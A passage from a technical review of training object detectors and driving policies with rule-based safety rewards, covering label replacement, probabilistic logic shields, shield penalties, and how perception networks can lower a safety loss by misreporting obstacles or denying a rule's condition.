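The perception reward $r_{pc}$ replaces the task reward and is higher when the boxes are more accurate. The rulebook reward $r_{rb}$ comes from the violation scores, summed from the current step to the end of the run, so a mistake in the first second can be penalized in full for a collision in the ninth. The constant $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two rewards.

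### The true label replaces the wrong one

The usual mixed reward subtracts the violation score, but this one adds it. As written, the formula would make a harmful detection more likely, with a larger increase for worse harm.

Fan and colleagues avoid this by changing the tokens before the update. If a wrong box leads to a violation, the training program replaces that box's five tokens with those of the true box. It then multiplies the log-probability of the true tokens by the violation score. If the box is right, or wrong without causing a violation, $r_{rb}$ is zero.

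The perception reward uses the same substitution. A box that overlaps a real object closely enough and has the right class earns a fixed reward $w$. The program replaces any other box with the true one and gives that the reward $w$ too. Together, the two parts have this effect:

| Sampled box | Box that training makes more likely | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The sampled box | $\beta w$ |
| Wrong, without a violation | The true box | $\beta w$ |
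| Wrong, leading to a violation score of $v$ | The true box | $\beta w + (1-\beta)v$ |

Ordinary supervised training also raises the log-probability of the true label, but typically with the same weight for every object. Here the weight rises with the harm the error caused. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $w = 1$, a harmless error has a weight of 0.5, and an error that leads to hitting a pedestrian at 10 m/s (a score of 110, including clearance) has a weight of 55.5. The "penalty" acts as a severity weight on the correct answer, so the method is closer to weighted supervised learning than to a plain policy gradient.

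Label replacement can raise the true token's score inside the network far more than a plain policy gradient does. Suppose the detector gives a wrong position a probability of 0.9, the true position 0.01, and all other tokens 0.09 between them. It samples the wrong position and gets a violation score of 10. A plain policy gradient with a penalty of 10 lowers the wrong token's score by 1 unit but raises the true token's score by only 0.1. The other 0.9 units go to other wrong tokens, because the penalty doesn't indicate which token was right. With label replacement, the true token's score rises by 9.9 units. This probably helps explain how 17 minutes of driving could change the detector at all.

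Label replacement has two more advantages over a plain penalty. A plain penalty for a near miss can punish a correct detection that came just before it, whereas label replacement gives a rule weight only to wrong detections. A plain penalty could also teach the detector to report pedestrians closer than they are, to compensate for a controller that brakes late. Label replacement avoids this because it always trains the detector towards the true position.

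The drawback is that training requires the true box for every error it corrects. A simulator has these boxes, but a recorded drive has them only if someone labels it. The update also no longer follows the gradient of expected violations, because that gradient requires the log-probability of the tokens the detector sampled. Only the way training finds and weighs errors still comes from reinforcement learning. The detector samples boxes, the car drives on them, and the drive shows which errors mattered. Like a plain policy gradient, this method doesn't need derivatives of the controller or the rules.

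Fan and colleagues leave out some important details. They describe the replacement for a box that the detector produced, but not for a pedestrian it missed, where there are no tokens to replace. They also don't explain what the true label is for a box around empty road, or how the program decides which of several wrong boxes led to a violation.

### Violations in clear weather and fog

Fan and colleagues trained one detector with the perception reward only, one with the rulebook reward only, and one with a mixture. All the training took place in clear weather. They then tested the detectors on a different map, in clear weather and in fog, with these violation scores:

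| Weather | Training | Collision | Clearance | Braking | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Perception only | 42.8 | 56.8 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 105.6 |
| Clear | Rules only | 25.1 | 51.4 | 0 | 0 | 76.5 |
| Clear | Mixed | 45.7 | 54.2 | 0 | 2.5 | 102.3 |
| Fog | Perception only | 303.6 | 171.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 479.3 |
| Fog | Rules only | 47.4 | 81.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 129.4 |
| Fog | Mixed | 86.1 | 73.1 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 164.0 |

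In fog, rule-only training cut the total by 73% compared with perception-only training, and mixed training cut it by 66%. In clear weather, the reductions were 28% and 3%, and the mixed detector's collision score was slightly higher than the perception-only detector's.

The mixed result is hard to interpret because Fan and colleagues don't state the value of $\beta$ or $w$. If the perception reward dominated the mixture, a small improvement in clear weather would be unsurprising. A sweep over $\beta$ could show whether some mixture beats rule-only training.

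They also don't report how much the scores vary between random seeds or how many drives each score covers. The collision rule scores each time step of contact by squared speed. In clear weather, the gap between the perception-only and rule-only detectors is 17.7, which a single time step of contact at 4.2 m/s would produce. The gap in fog is 256, equivalent to one time step at 16 m/s. If the test was small, one or two crashes could have decided the ranking. The fog result is more convincing because the clearance score, which builds up over many time steps, also fell by more than half.

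### Accuracy on the objects that matter

Fan and colleagues also measured accuracy separately for the objects that the rules concern, which are those in the car's lane and travelling in the same direction, and for all other objects:

| Fog density | Relevant objects: perception only | Rules only | Mixed | Other objects: perception only | Rules only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 84% | 78% | 66% | 58% | 68% |
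| 20 | 38% | 71% | 73% | 39% | 49% | 73% |
| 40 | 25% | 63% | 69% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| 60 | 13% | 28% | 33% | 3% | 6% | 3% |

In clear weather, rule-only training had the effect expected from severity weighting. The resulting detector was 30 percentage points more accurate than the perception-only detector on relevant objects and 8 points less accurate on the rest. Mixed training kept most of the gain on relevant objects without losing accuracy on the others.

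But better accuracy on relevant objects didn't reliably mean fewer violations. In clear weather, the mixed detector was 24 points more accurate on them than the perception-only detector, but their violation totals were almost the same. At a fog density of 40, the level used to score violations in fog, the mixed detector was more accurate than the rule-only detector on both kinds of object but still had more violations. This may be due to chance, or to the timing and distance of the errors, since missing a car for one frame at 60 metres rarely matters.

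The perception-only detector also did oddly badly in fog. Its accuracy on other objects fell from 66% to 5%, while the rule-only detector still scored 40%, even though its reward largely ignored those objects. Perhaps perception-only training, in which every box counts, fitted the detector too closely to clear weather in CARLA, while rule-only training preserved more of what it had learned earlier. Much of the advantage in fog would then come from avoiding this damage, not from learning the rules. Scores for the detector before reinforcement learning would help test this, but Fan and colleagues don't report any.

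### The perfect-detector assumption

The method assumes that the controller breaks no rules when the detector is perfect. This can fail, for example when a pedestrian steps off the kerb just ahead of the car. Label replacement limits the damage in training, because the violation has no effect on the detector if every box was correct. If the image also contained an unrelated wrong box, the program might attribute the crash to that box and give its error a very large weight. That would waste training on a harmless error, although the update would still push the detector towards the true label.

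The assumption matters more for interpreting the results. Some of the 76.5 points that the rule-only detector scored in clear weather may come from violations that no detector could have prevented. Driving the same test scenarios with the true boxes would show how many points these account for. Without that measurement, readers cannot tell whether the rule-only detector removed most of the avoidable violations or only a few.

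Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, start from a similar assumption but leave the detector unchanged. Before the drive, they fit a model that estimates which true states could have produced a given perception output. During the drive, the car acts on the riskiest of those states. If the detector reports a gap of 30 metres and the true gap could be anywhere from 22 to 35, the controller acts as if the gap were 22 metres. In simulated tests of adaptive cruise control, the correction prevented a safety violation in 33 of 45 scenarios where the original system had one, and journeys took 2.8% longer on average. The correction depends on the estimated range containing the true state, and Miao and colleagues attribute the remaining 12 failures to cases where the range did not contain it.

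### Why false alarms need their own rules

A detector that reports a car directly ahead in every image would keep its own car at a standstill. A stationary car violates neither the collision rule nor the clearance rule, so under those two rules alone this useless detector would receive no penalty. This is the inaction trap again, but here the detector's false reports cause the controller to keep the car still.

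The braking and progress rules penalize false alarms. Braking at 5 m/s² for one second on a clear road scores 50 on the braking rule alone. If the progress rule requires half the target acceleration, ten seconds at a standstill also scores 50, about half as much as hitting a pedestrian at 10 m/s.

Under a plain penalty, leaving out these two rules would reward false alarms, because they would prevent collisions without incurring a penalty. The effect would be milder under label replacement, where false alarms would have a rule weight of zero and rule-only training would leave them uncorrected. Training could still make them more common indirectly, if correcting missed objects made the detector more likely to report objects in general and nothing counteracted this.

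### Earlier and later rewards for detectors

Susano Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, developed the recipe that Fan and colleagues adapted. They trained a detector on labelled images and then tuned it with REINFORCE. For each image, the detector samples two sets of boxes. The method multiplies the log-probability of the first set by its reward minus the reward of the second set, which serves as the baseline.

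One of their rewards counts the real objects found and subtracts 0.3 for each duplicate box. If the first set finds four objects with one duplicate and the second finds three with none, the difference is 3.7 − 3 = 0.7, and training makes the first set more likely. This is a true policy gradient, because it changes the probability of the boxes that the detector sampled. (A separate supervised loss teaches the detector how confident to be in each box.)

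Tuning for average precision raised the score on COCO from 39.2% to 54.3%. A Pix2Seq model of the same size, trained on specially altered data, had reached 47.1%. Susano Pinto and colleagues warned that a model may exploit weaknesses in a reward, and that a standard metric may differ from what users need. They suggested rewarding the performance of a whole system, for example by tuning a perception model for the probability that a robot grasps an object. A penalty for rule violations in a simulated drive is a reward of this kind.

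Most later work on detectors kept the reward at the level of the image. In *Perception-R1*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to tune a general vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. When an image contains several objects, their program must decide which predicted box to compare with which real one. It chooses the pairing with the highest total reward, then scores the overlap of the boxes, their classes and the number of objects found, with an extra penalty for misses.

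Average precision on COCO rose from 16.1% to 31.9%, compared with 25.9% for supervised fine-tuning. Comparing boxes in the order the model listed them, instead of finding the best pairing, gave only 23.5%. Yu and colleagues also added the parts of the reward one at a time, using 10,000 training images:

| Reward | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Format and overlap | 18.8% |
| Plus class | 20.2% |
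| Plus a score for finding the right number of objects | 27.6% |
| Plus a penalty for misses | 28.1% |

The explicit penalty for misses added only half a point, probably because the score for the number of objects already fell when the model missed one. The final 31.9% was well below the 42.0% of DETR, a specialised detector from 2020.

Other general models have since caught up with some specialised detectors. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (Jiang, Huo and colleagues, 2025) combined supervised training on 22 million examples with GRPO. Its 3-billion-parameter model was not trained on COCO, but scored higher on that dataset than the detectors DINO and Grounding DINO on F1, which penalises both missed objects and false alarms.

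Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues (2026), in *Falcon Perception-HD*, use an even simpler reward,

$$r = -(\text{misses} + 0.3 \times \text{false alarms}).$$

The reward penalizes missed objects more than false boxes because the model tended to report too few objects in crowded images, and stronger penalties for false boxes worked less well. For example, a model that finds 90 of 100 objects and adds 10 false boxes scores −13, while one that finds 80 and adds none scores −20. The tuned model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, reached an F1 score of 73.9% on very crowded scenes, compared with 37.4% for the model of Jiang and colleagues.

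Chaybouti and colleagues ran reinforcement learning only on images that contained the requested object, so the model's first token always indicated that the object was present. They report that training on this token gradually made the model worse at recognising when an object was absent. They therefore applied a stop-gradient to this token, so that its training signal no longer changed the model's weights. The model then became better at recognising absent objects, even though reinforcement learning included no examples of them.

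These rewards can make misses more expensive than false alarms, but like average precision, they don't distinguish dangerous misses from harmless ones.

### AutoDrive-P³

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined detection and driving in a single reward. Their vision-language model, AutoDrive-P³, lists the important objects in a scene, predicts what each will do, and then writes a path for the car. GRPO trains it on

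$$R = R_{\text{format}} + 2R_{\text{perc}} + 2R_{\text{pred}} + 5R_{\text{plan}},$$

up to a common scale. When there are objects to find and the model reports some, the perception reward is the average overlap of the matched boxes times the average of precision (the share of reported objects that are real) and recall. The prediction reward is that same product times a score for predicting the objects' behaviour. The planning reward is $2/(1+e^{D})$, where $D$ is the average distance in metres between the planned path and the one the human driver took.

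Suppose a scene has two important objects and the model finds both, with an average overlap of 0.8 and correct predictions. The perception and prediction rewards are 0.8 each. If the model misses one object, recall falls to 0.5 and both rewards fall to 0.6, which lowers the total by 0.8. Increasing the distance from the human path from 0.3 to 0.6 metres lowers the total by 0.7. The penalty for missing an object is therefore about the same as for an extra 30 centimetres of deviation, whether or not the missed object would have caused a crash.

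Ye and colleagues used labels to mark which objects matter. They filtered out distant objects and had people check the rest, keeping those a human driver would watch to avoid danger. Fan and colleagues instead used the simulated drive to determine how much each error matters.

On nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives, Ye and colleagues compared three versions:

| Training | Perception score | Prediction score | Planned paths with a collision within 3 seconds | Average over 1, 2 and 3 seconds |
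|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.40% | 0.17% |
| Followed by GRPO on planning only | Not reported | Not reported | 0.24% | 0.12% |
| Followed by GRPO on the full reward | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.15% | 0.06% |

Rewarding perception and prediction as well as planning halved the average collision rate. This suggests that a direct reward for detection helps a planner that depends on detection. But the rates are so low that, with about 6,000 test frames, the difference between 0.24% and 0.15% would be about five frames if each frame counts once. Without a perception score for planning-only training, it is also unclear whether that version planned better with unchanged perception or improved its perception as a side effect.

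The planning reward for nuScenes measures only distance from the human path and includes no traffic rules. For NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates short drives from recorded data, Ye and colleagues added the benchmark's own score to the reward. That score multiplies ratings for avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable area by a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort, so a serious violation can reduce the whole score to zero. AutoDrive-P³ scored 90.6 out of 100, compared with 88.3 for the best earlier system in their comparison and 94.8 for human drivers. Ye and colleagues list training in offline simulators as a limitation and plan to move to closed-loop settings.

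### System-level training since 2024

The experiment by Fan and colleagues, in which rule violations from simulated drives are used to retrain a separate detector, still seems to have no direct successor. Later driving systems often use reinforcement learning to improve only the planner. *PerlAD* (2026) trains perception on labelled data, freezes it, and then uses REINFORCE to train the part that controls speed. *AXE* (2026), an entry in a closed-loop driving challenge, freezes the original 48.3-million-parameter network and uses PPO to train 0.54 million additional parameters in the planner. Its safety filter for candidate paths relies on the model's own perception, so a path towards an undetected object can pass.

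Other systems train a vision-language model as a whole. *FocusDrive* (2026) rewards each response with the NAVSIM score of its planned path. The same reward applies to the text about what the model sees, but no separate reward measures whether that text is accurate. *Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a weighted sum of rewards for format, short-term prediction, generated images, actions and the final path.

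The planner can also guide perception without any retraining. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) inserts imaginary objects into the planner's input to find where an unseen object would change the car's action. The system then runs a high-resolution detector only on those places and on the detected objects that the current action depends on. On three driving datasets, it chose the same action as full high-resolution detection in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, using 22% to 27% of the pixels. The same test could in principle supply severity weights for training without a full simulated drive, although the paper doesn't use it that way. It would show whether an error changes the next action, but not whether that change leads to a crash.

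The closest later design is for robots that move among people. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) trains perception on a weighted sum of the PPO loss and a supervised perception loss. Because the policy is also a neural network, the PPO signal passes through it to the perception network, without any need to sample detections or replace labels. The PPO loss is meant to make perception focus on the people who matter most for the robot's route, while the supervised loss keeps its estimates close to their true positions. The paper compares this design with one version that blocks the PPO signal from reaching perception and another that freezes perception.

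## Passing the gradient through a differentiable rule check

A policy gradient treats the rule check as a black box that returns a score. If the designer builds the check from additions and multiplications, training can calculate how the result changes with each input probability, including those from a perception network. The gradient then reaches the perception network through the written rule, rather than through a neural policy as in the social-navigation robot.

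The probabilistic shield of Yang and colleagues works this way, with the rule written in ProbLog, a programming language in which facts can have probabilities. In the earlier obstacle example, ProbLog computes the 0.28 probability that accelerating is safe by adding the probability of no obstacle (0.2) to the probability of an obstacle without a crash (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08).

If $p$ is the probability of an obstacle, the probability that accelerating is safe is $1 - 0.9p$. Its slope is −0.9, so raising $p$ by 0.1 lowers it by 0.09. For longer programs, a compiler produces a circuit of sums and products once, before training. This circuit then computes both the probability of safety and all of its slopes.

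### The shielded policy and the safety loss

Suppose the car's policy accelerates with probability 0.5 and otherwise picks an action that is completely safe. The safety of the policy is the average over its actions,

$$P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s) = \sum_a P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s),$$

which is 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.64. The shielded policy multiplies each action's probability by its safety relative to this average:

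$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)}{P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s)}\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

The probability of accelerating falls to 0.5 × 0.28/0.64 = 0.22, and the overall safety rises to 0.84. The shield can never lower the calculated safety. The new safety is the average of the squared action safeties divided by the average action safety, and an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average.

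Yang and colleagues train this shielded policy with a method they call probabilistic logic policy gradients (PLPG). Training moves the parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}\left[\sum_t \Psi_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi^+(a_t \mid s_t) + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe} \mid s_t)\right],$$

where $\Psi_t$ is the return or advantage and $\alpha$ is the safety coefficient. (Their paper prints a minus sign before $\alpha$, which would make the policy less safe. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, subtract the logarithm from a loss that training minimises, which agrees with the plus sign here.)

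The first term is an ordinary policy gradient for the shielded policy. It can reinforce a dangerous action, because the car in the example still accelerates 22% of the time and may get a high reward without crashing.

The second term reduces the *safety loss*, $-\log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe} \mid s)$. This loss is zero for a completely safe policy, 0.17 in the example, and 4.6 for a policy that is safe with probability 1%. The coefficient $\alpha$ has the same role as a penalty weight, but the safety loss doesn't require an actual violation. In every state the car visits, the program calculates the safety of all available actions, so training can discourage accelerating even if the car never tries it. But the loss measures predicted danger, so an error in the rule or the obstacle probability also affects training.

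### Shields that reject actions

A standard shield makes the agent choose again until it picks a permitted action, so the agent may act on a different policy from the one that training updates. Suppose a driving policy accelerates with probability 0.8, brakes with probability 0.1 and steers with probability 0.1. If the shield forbids accelerating, the car brakes or steers with probability 0.5 each. If both actions earn a return of 1, changing the policy cannot improve the car's expected return.

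A training program that uses the original probabilities will still change the policy. If both permitted actions, braking and steering, earn +1, the average gradient on the network's scores for accelerating, braking and steering is −0.8, +0.4 and +0.4. If both earn −1, the signs reverse, and training raises the score for accelerating, which the shield never allows. Subtracting the average return of the permitted actions as a baseline cancels this error only if the baseline is accurate.

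Yang and colleagues argue that this mismatch can prevent an agent with a rejecting shield from finding the best policy, even when its safety information is perfect. PLPG updates the same policy that selects the actions, so with perfect safety information it keeps the convergence guarantee of an ordinary policy gradient.

A rejecting shield can avoid the mismatch too. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recommend crediting the reward to the action that the shield allowed. They also note that algorithms that converge without a shield still converge with one, as long as the shield doesn't change during training. Some versions of PPO accept a list of forbidden actions and set their probabilities to zero, so the policy that chooses the actions is the same one that training updates.

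The remaining difference is how the shields handle uncertainty. A rejecting shield needs yes-or-no inputs, so it rounds a 60% chance of fire up to 1 and a 40% chance down to 0. The agent can then move where the chance of fire is 40% as if there were no risk, while a probabilistic shield makes that move less likely.

### Results from 2023

Yang and colleagues tested PLPG in three simple simulated environments, with two versions of each. In Stars, an agent has to collect stars on a grid without stepping into a fire. In Pacman, the fires move. In Car Racing, a car has to drive round a track without touching the grass. Each agent trained for 600,000 steps, with five random seeds.

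The shields relied on small image networks that reported fire or grass next to the agent. Yang and colleagues trained these networks on 2,000 to 3,000 images, until they were more than 99% accurate on 100 validation examples, and then froze them. The table shows the violations during training with these imperfect sensors, on a scale from 0 to 1 that differs between tasks:

| Task | PPO without a shield | Rejecting shield | PLPG |
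|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, predictable moves | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars, random moves | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing, curvier track | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

Yang and colleagues report that PLPG had 51.3% fewer violations than PPO and 24.5% fewer than the rejecting shield. These figures look more like differences on the 0-to-1 scale than relative reductions. The column averages are 0.78 for PPO, 0.55 for the rejecting shield and 0.33 for PLPG, which give relative reductions of about 58% and 41%. PLPG also earned slightly more reward than either of the other two.

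Nearly three-quarters of the advantage over the rejecting shield comes from Car Racing. On the smoother track, the rejecting shield was worse than no shield. The sensors detect grass beside the car but not the car's speed, so a move that looks safe can still carry the car off the track. Yang and colleagues argue that an agent has to take some risks to learn this, which a shield that treats its sensor readings as certain doesn't allow.

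They also tried five values of $\alpha$. Averaged over the six tasks, the results were:

| Safety coefficient $\alpha$ | Reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The best values of the coefficient $\alpha$ were generally between 0.1 and 1. A coefficient of 0.1 removed more than a quarter of the violations with almost no loss of reward, while a coefficient of 5 led to more violations than a coefficient of 0. The safety loss covers only the next step or two, so a very large coefficient may outweigh what the policy learns from the reward about later dangers. The comparison with the other methods uses the safest $\alpha$ for each task, chosen from these same results, so it probably makes PLPG look slightly better than it is.

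The first row is PLPG without its safety term. A version with the safety term but no shielded policy gradient averaged 0.55 violations, compared with 0.33 for the full method. In Pacman, the shielded policy gradient alone was as safe as the full method. In Car Racing, where the sensors do not detect the car's momentum, it was less safe than the safety term alone.

### Looking further ahead

A shield that considers only the next move can let an agent walk into a dead end. In Pacman, Yang and colleagues extended the logic program to cover more steps:

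| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Seconds per evaluation | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | Not reported |

Looking further ahead made the agent safer, but the cost grew exponentially. At 27 seconds each, 600,000 separate evaluations would take about 190 days.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) learns long-range safety from the one-step check, so the logic program never has to evaluate more than one step. The agent chooses between longer manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction on the left, and a second network estimates the probability that the whole manoeuvre stays safe. After each step, training moves this estimate towards the probability that the step is safe multiplied by the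 estimated probability that the rest of the manoeuvre is safe. A manoeuvre with three steps that are each 90% safe gets an estimate of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

In a simulated city where the agent sometimes repeated its last move by accident, the method led to 75% fewer violations than the one-step shield, or 98% fewer when the safety network was trained beforehand. On a larger map, the agent with the one-step shield never learned to reach its goal. Neither did plain PPO choosing single moves, so the method's longer manoeuvres probably explain why it did better there.

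With each of six fixed penalties, from 0.1 to 1 point per violation, the agent finished training on the larger map with a return of zero. Reaching the goal was worth 1 point. The same agent learned the task without a penalty. All these tests assumed perfect sensors, so they don't show whether the method handles perception errors as well as PLPG does.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, look ahead with a learned simulator instead of a logic program. They adapted PLPG to continuous actions and compared it with a plain penalty, using a run-time shield in both cases. On one navigation task, the simpler penalty was competitive early on, with about 9,400 violations in the first million frames compared with 13,900 for the adapted PLPG. But in runs of 10 million frames, the penalty's return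 ended at 16.6, compared with 19.5 for the adapted PLPG, and they report that its training appeared to diverge.

### Penalties for blocked actions

A shield that blocks unsafe actions can also teach the agent to avoid them if each block incurs a penalty. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake. The shield calculates the probability that each move leads to a collision within a fixed number of steps, and blocks the move if that probability exceeds a threshold. In two of the four training conditions, each blocked move also subtracted 100 points. The agents learned with deep Q-learning instead of a policy gradient.

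After training, each agent played 1,000 games without the shield and 1,000 with it:

| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalty | 741 | 925 |

The penalty helped, but the agent that had crashed during training learned to avoid collisions better. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty is harder to learn from because it applies to moves that might cause a crash later, instead of the move that causes it. The unshielded agent may also have had more practice at escaping dangerous positions. The results seem to come from one trained agent per row, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the gap. With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well.

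PLPG also depends on its shield in this way. In the obstacle example, the underlying policy still accelerates half the time, and the shield reduces this to 22%. The safety loss applies to the shielded policy, so it doesn't require the underlying policy to be safe without the shield. A designer who trains with the shield should therefore keep it on after training.

A logic program can also serve as a run-time check without reinforcement learning. *PL-Guard* (2026) uses ProbLog to check a language model's answers against a safety policy. It let through far fewer unsafe answers than a language model used as a judge, but caused more refusals of acceptable requests.

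### Matching a label instead of maximising safety

In PLPG, the perception network is frozen, so the safety loss can change only the agent's actions. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a differentiable rule check to train perception instead. Its method, NEUPRO, learns to judge from a photograph whether a robot is breaking a safety rule that experts wrote in advance, but it doesn't train a policy.

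Suppose a rule forbids a robot from holding scissors close to a person. An existing object detector, Grounding DINO, finds the objects, and a small trainable network estimates the probability of each statement in the rule. If the network gives "the robot is holding scissors" a probability of 0.9 and "the scissors are close to a person" 0.3, NEUPRO multiplies them to get a 0.27 probability of a violation. When several objects could break the same rule, NEUPRO combines their results with a smooth version of the maximum.

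Each training image has a label $y$, which is 1 if the scene obeys the rule and 0 if it breaks it. With $\hat y$ as the predicted probability that the scene obeys the rule, here 0.73, training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$-\left[\,y \log \hat y + (1-y)\log(1-\hat y)\,\right].$$

If the image shows a violation, the loss is $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$, and training raises both probabilities. If the scene is safe, the loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$, and training lowers them. The gradient passes through the rule to each statement's probability, so the statements don't need separate labels.

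Maximising predicted safety would use $-\log 0.73$ for every image. Training would then lower the probability that the scissors are close to a person even when they are touching, which is how a safety loss can distort perception. (With PLPG's shield in between, the distortion takes a different form. In the obstacle example, the loss would push an obstacle probability below about 0.65 towards 0 and a higher one towards 1, whether or not the obstacle was there.)

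Ye and colleagues tested NEUPRO on seven kinds of robot safety problem, using their own set of real photographs. It classified 92% of scenes correctly when it handled all seven together. Qwen3.5, a general vision-language model with 9 billion parameters, reached 55% with the rules in its prompt but no training on these photographs. Ordinary classifiers trained separately for each problem came closer, scoring between 79% and 98%, compared with 92% to 100% for NEUPRO.

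The written rules also let NEUPRO use background knowledge, such as that a cup held above a laptop is dangerous but a towel is not. NEUPRO classified every test image of this kind correctly, while Qwen3.5 without the rules called nearly all of them safe, including every one with a hard object.

NEUPRO evaluates single photographs, so it can't determine whether an object is about to fall. It also has no information about objects that Grounding DINO fails to detect. A rule label could therefore correct a misjudged distance to a pedestrian, but not the omission of a pedestrian from the object list.

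*Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) combines label matching with policy training. The environment labels each action by whether it broke a constraint. A perception network learns to predict these labels through the rules, and the agent uses the network's most likely reading of the scene to exclude forbidden actions. The perception network is frozen while PPO updates the policy and is trained separately every 1,000 steps, so the policy's reward can't change how the network reads the scene.

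On 5-by-5 Sudoku puzzles made from images of handwritten digits, 2.5% of episodes contained a violation by the end of training, compared with 53.7% for PLPG. Part of the gap may come from how the two methods restrict actions, since Sudoku rules are absolute and PLPG only makes a bad move less likely. The perception network needs examples of broken rules, so the agent commits more violations early in training. These violations are harmless in a puzzle, but an agent learning to drive a car would have to collect those examples in a simulator.

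## Keeping perception accurate when a later check depends on it

When a safety loss passes through a rule check, its gradient can reach both the driving policy and the perception network. Changing either one can lower the loss, but changing the perception network may lower it without making the car safer.

### Two ways to lower the same loss

In the obstacle example, let $p$ be the probability that the perception network assigns to an obstacle and $q$ the probability that the car accelerates. With the same 0.9 chance that accelerating into an obstacle causes a crash, the check calculates

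$$P(\text{safe}) = 1 - 0.9\,p\,q.$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.5$, this is 0.64. The safety loss, $-\log P(\text{safe})$, has the slopes

$$\frac{0.9\,q}{1-0.9\,pq} = 0.70 \text{ in } p, \qquad \frac{0.9\,p}{1-0.9\,pq} = 1.13 \text{ in } q.$$

Both slopes are positive, so training lowers both probabilities. Lowering $q$ makes the car accelerate less often, and lowering $p$ makes the network report fewer obstacles. If $p$ falls to 0.1 and $q$ stays at 0.5, the calculated safety rises to 0.955 although the car drives as before. If the obstacle is there, the actual probability of safety is 0.55 both before and after $p$ falls.

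The task reward makes this worse. Suppose accelerating earns 1 point more than the alternatives and the safety coefficient is 1, so training maximises $q + \log P(\text{safe})$. The slope in $q$ is then 1 − 1.13 = −0.13, while the slope in $p$ is still −0.70. The task reward cancels most of the pressure to drive more carefully and none of the pressure to report fewer obstacles. With a safety coefficient of 0.5, the slopes are +0.44 and −0.35, so training makes the car accelerate more often and report fewer obstacles at the same time. (This leaves out any task reward that the car loses by crashing.)

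A rule check without derivatives can create the same incentive. At 10 m/s, the clearance rule gives a violation score of 2 when a pedestrian is 8 metres ahead. If the rule uses the detector's output, missing the pedestrian lowers the score to 0, and a policy gradient makes the miss more likely. If the rule uses the true positions, the score at that moment is 2 whether or not the detector misses the pedestrian, and a miss leads to a higher score later because the car doesn't brake.

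The problem therefore arises only when training can change the perception network and the loss or penalty depends on the perceived state. Probabilistic logic policy gradients avoid the first condition by freezing the perception network, and Fan and colleagues avoid the second by evaluating the rules on the simulator's true state.

### Satisfying a rule by denying its condition

The clearest evidence that networks exploit this kind of loophole comes from neurosymbolic learning, which combines neural networks with logical rules. The experiments in this field use supervised or partly supervised learning, with no reward or agent.

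Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, trained networks to read handwritten digits after removing every label for the digit 6. In place of the labels, they supplied a rule: if an image turned upside down is a 9, then the original image is a 6. A network can obey this rule by learning to recognise sixes, or by never reading an upside-down six as a 9. They compared several ways of turning the rule into a training signal:

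| Method | Upside-down sixes not read as 9 | Sixes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Semantic Loss | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| NeurASP | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepProbLog | 93.7% | 0.0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 77.7% | 92.3% |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0% | 97.7% |

Without the rule, the network correctly read 67% of upside-down sixes as nines, which is what they look like. After training with Semantic Loss, it read none of them as nines and had learned nothing new about sixes. DeepProbLog, which is based on the same language as the probabilistic shields, failed in nearly the same way.

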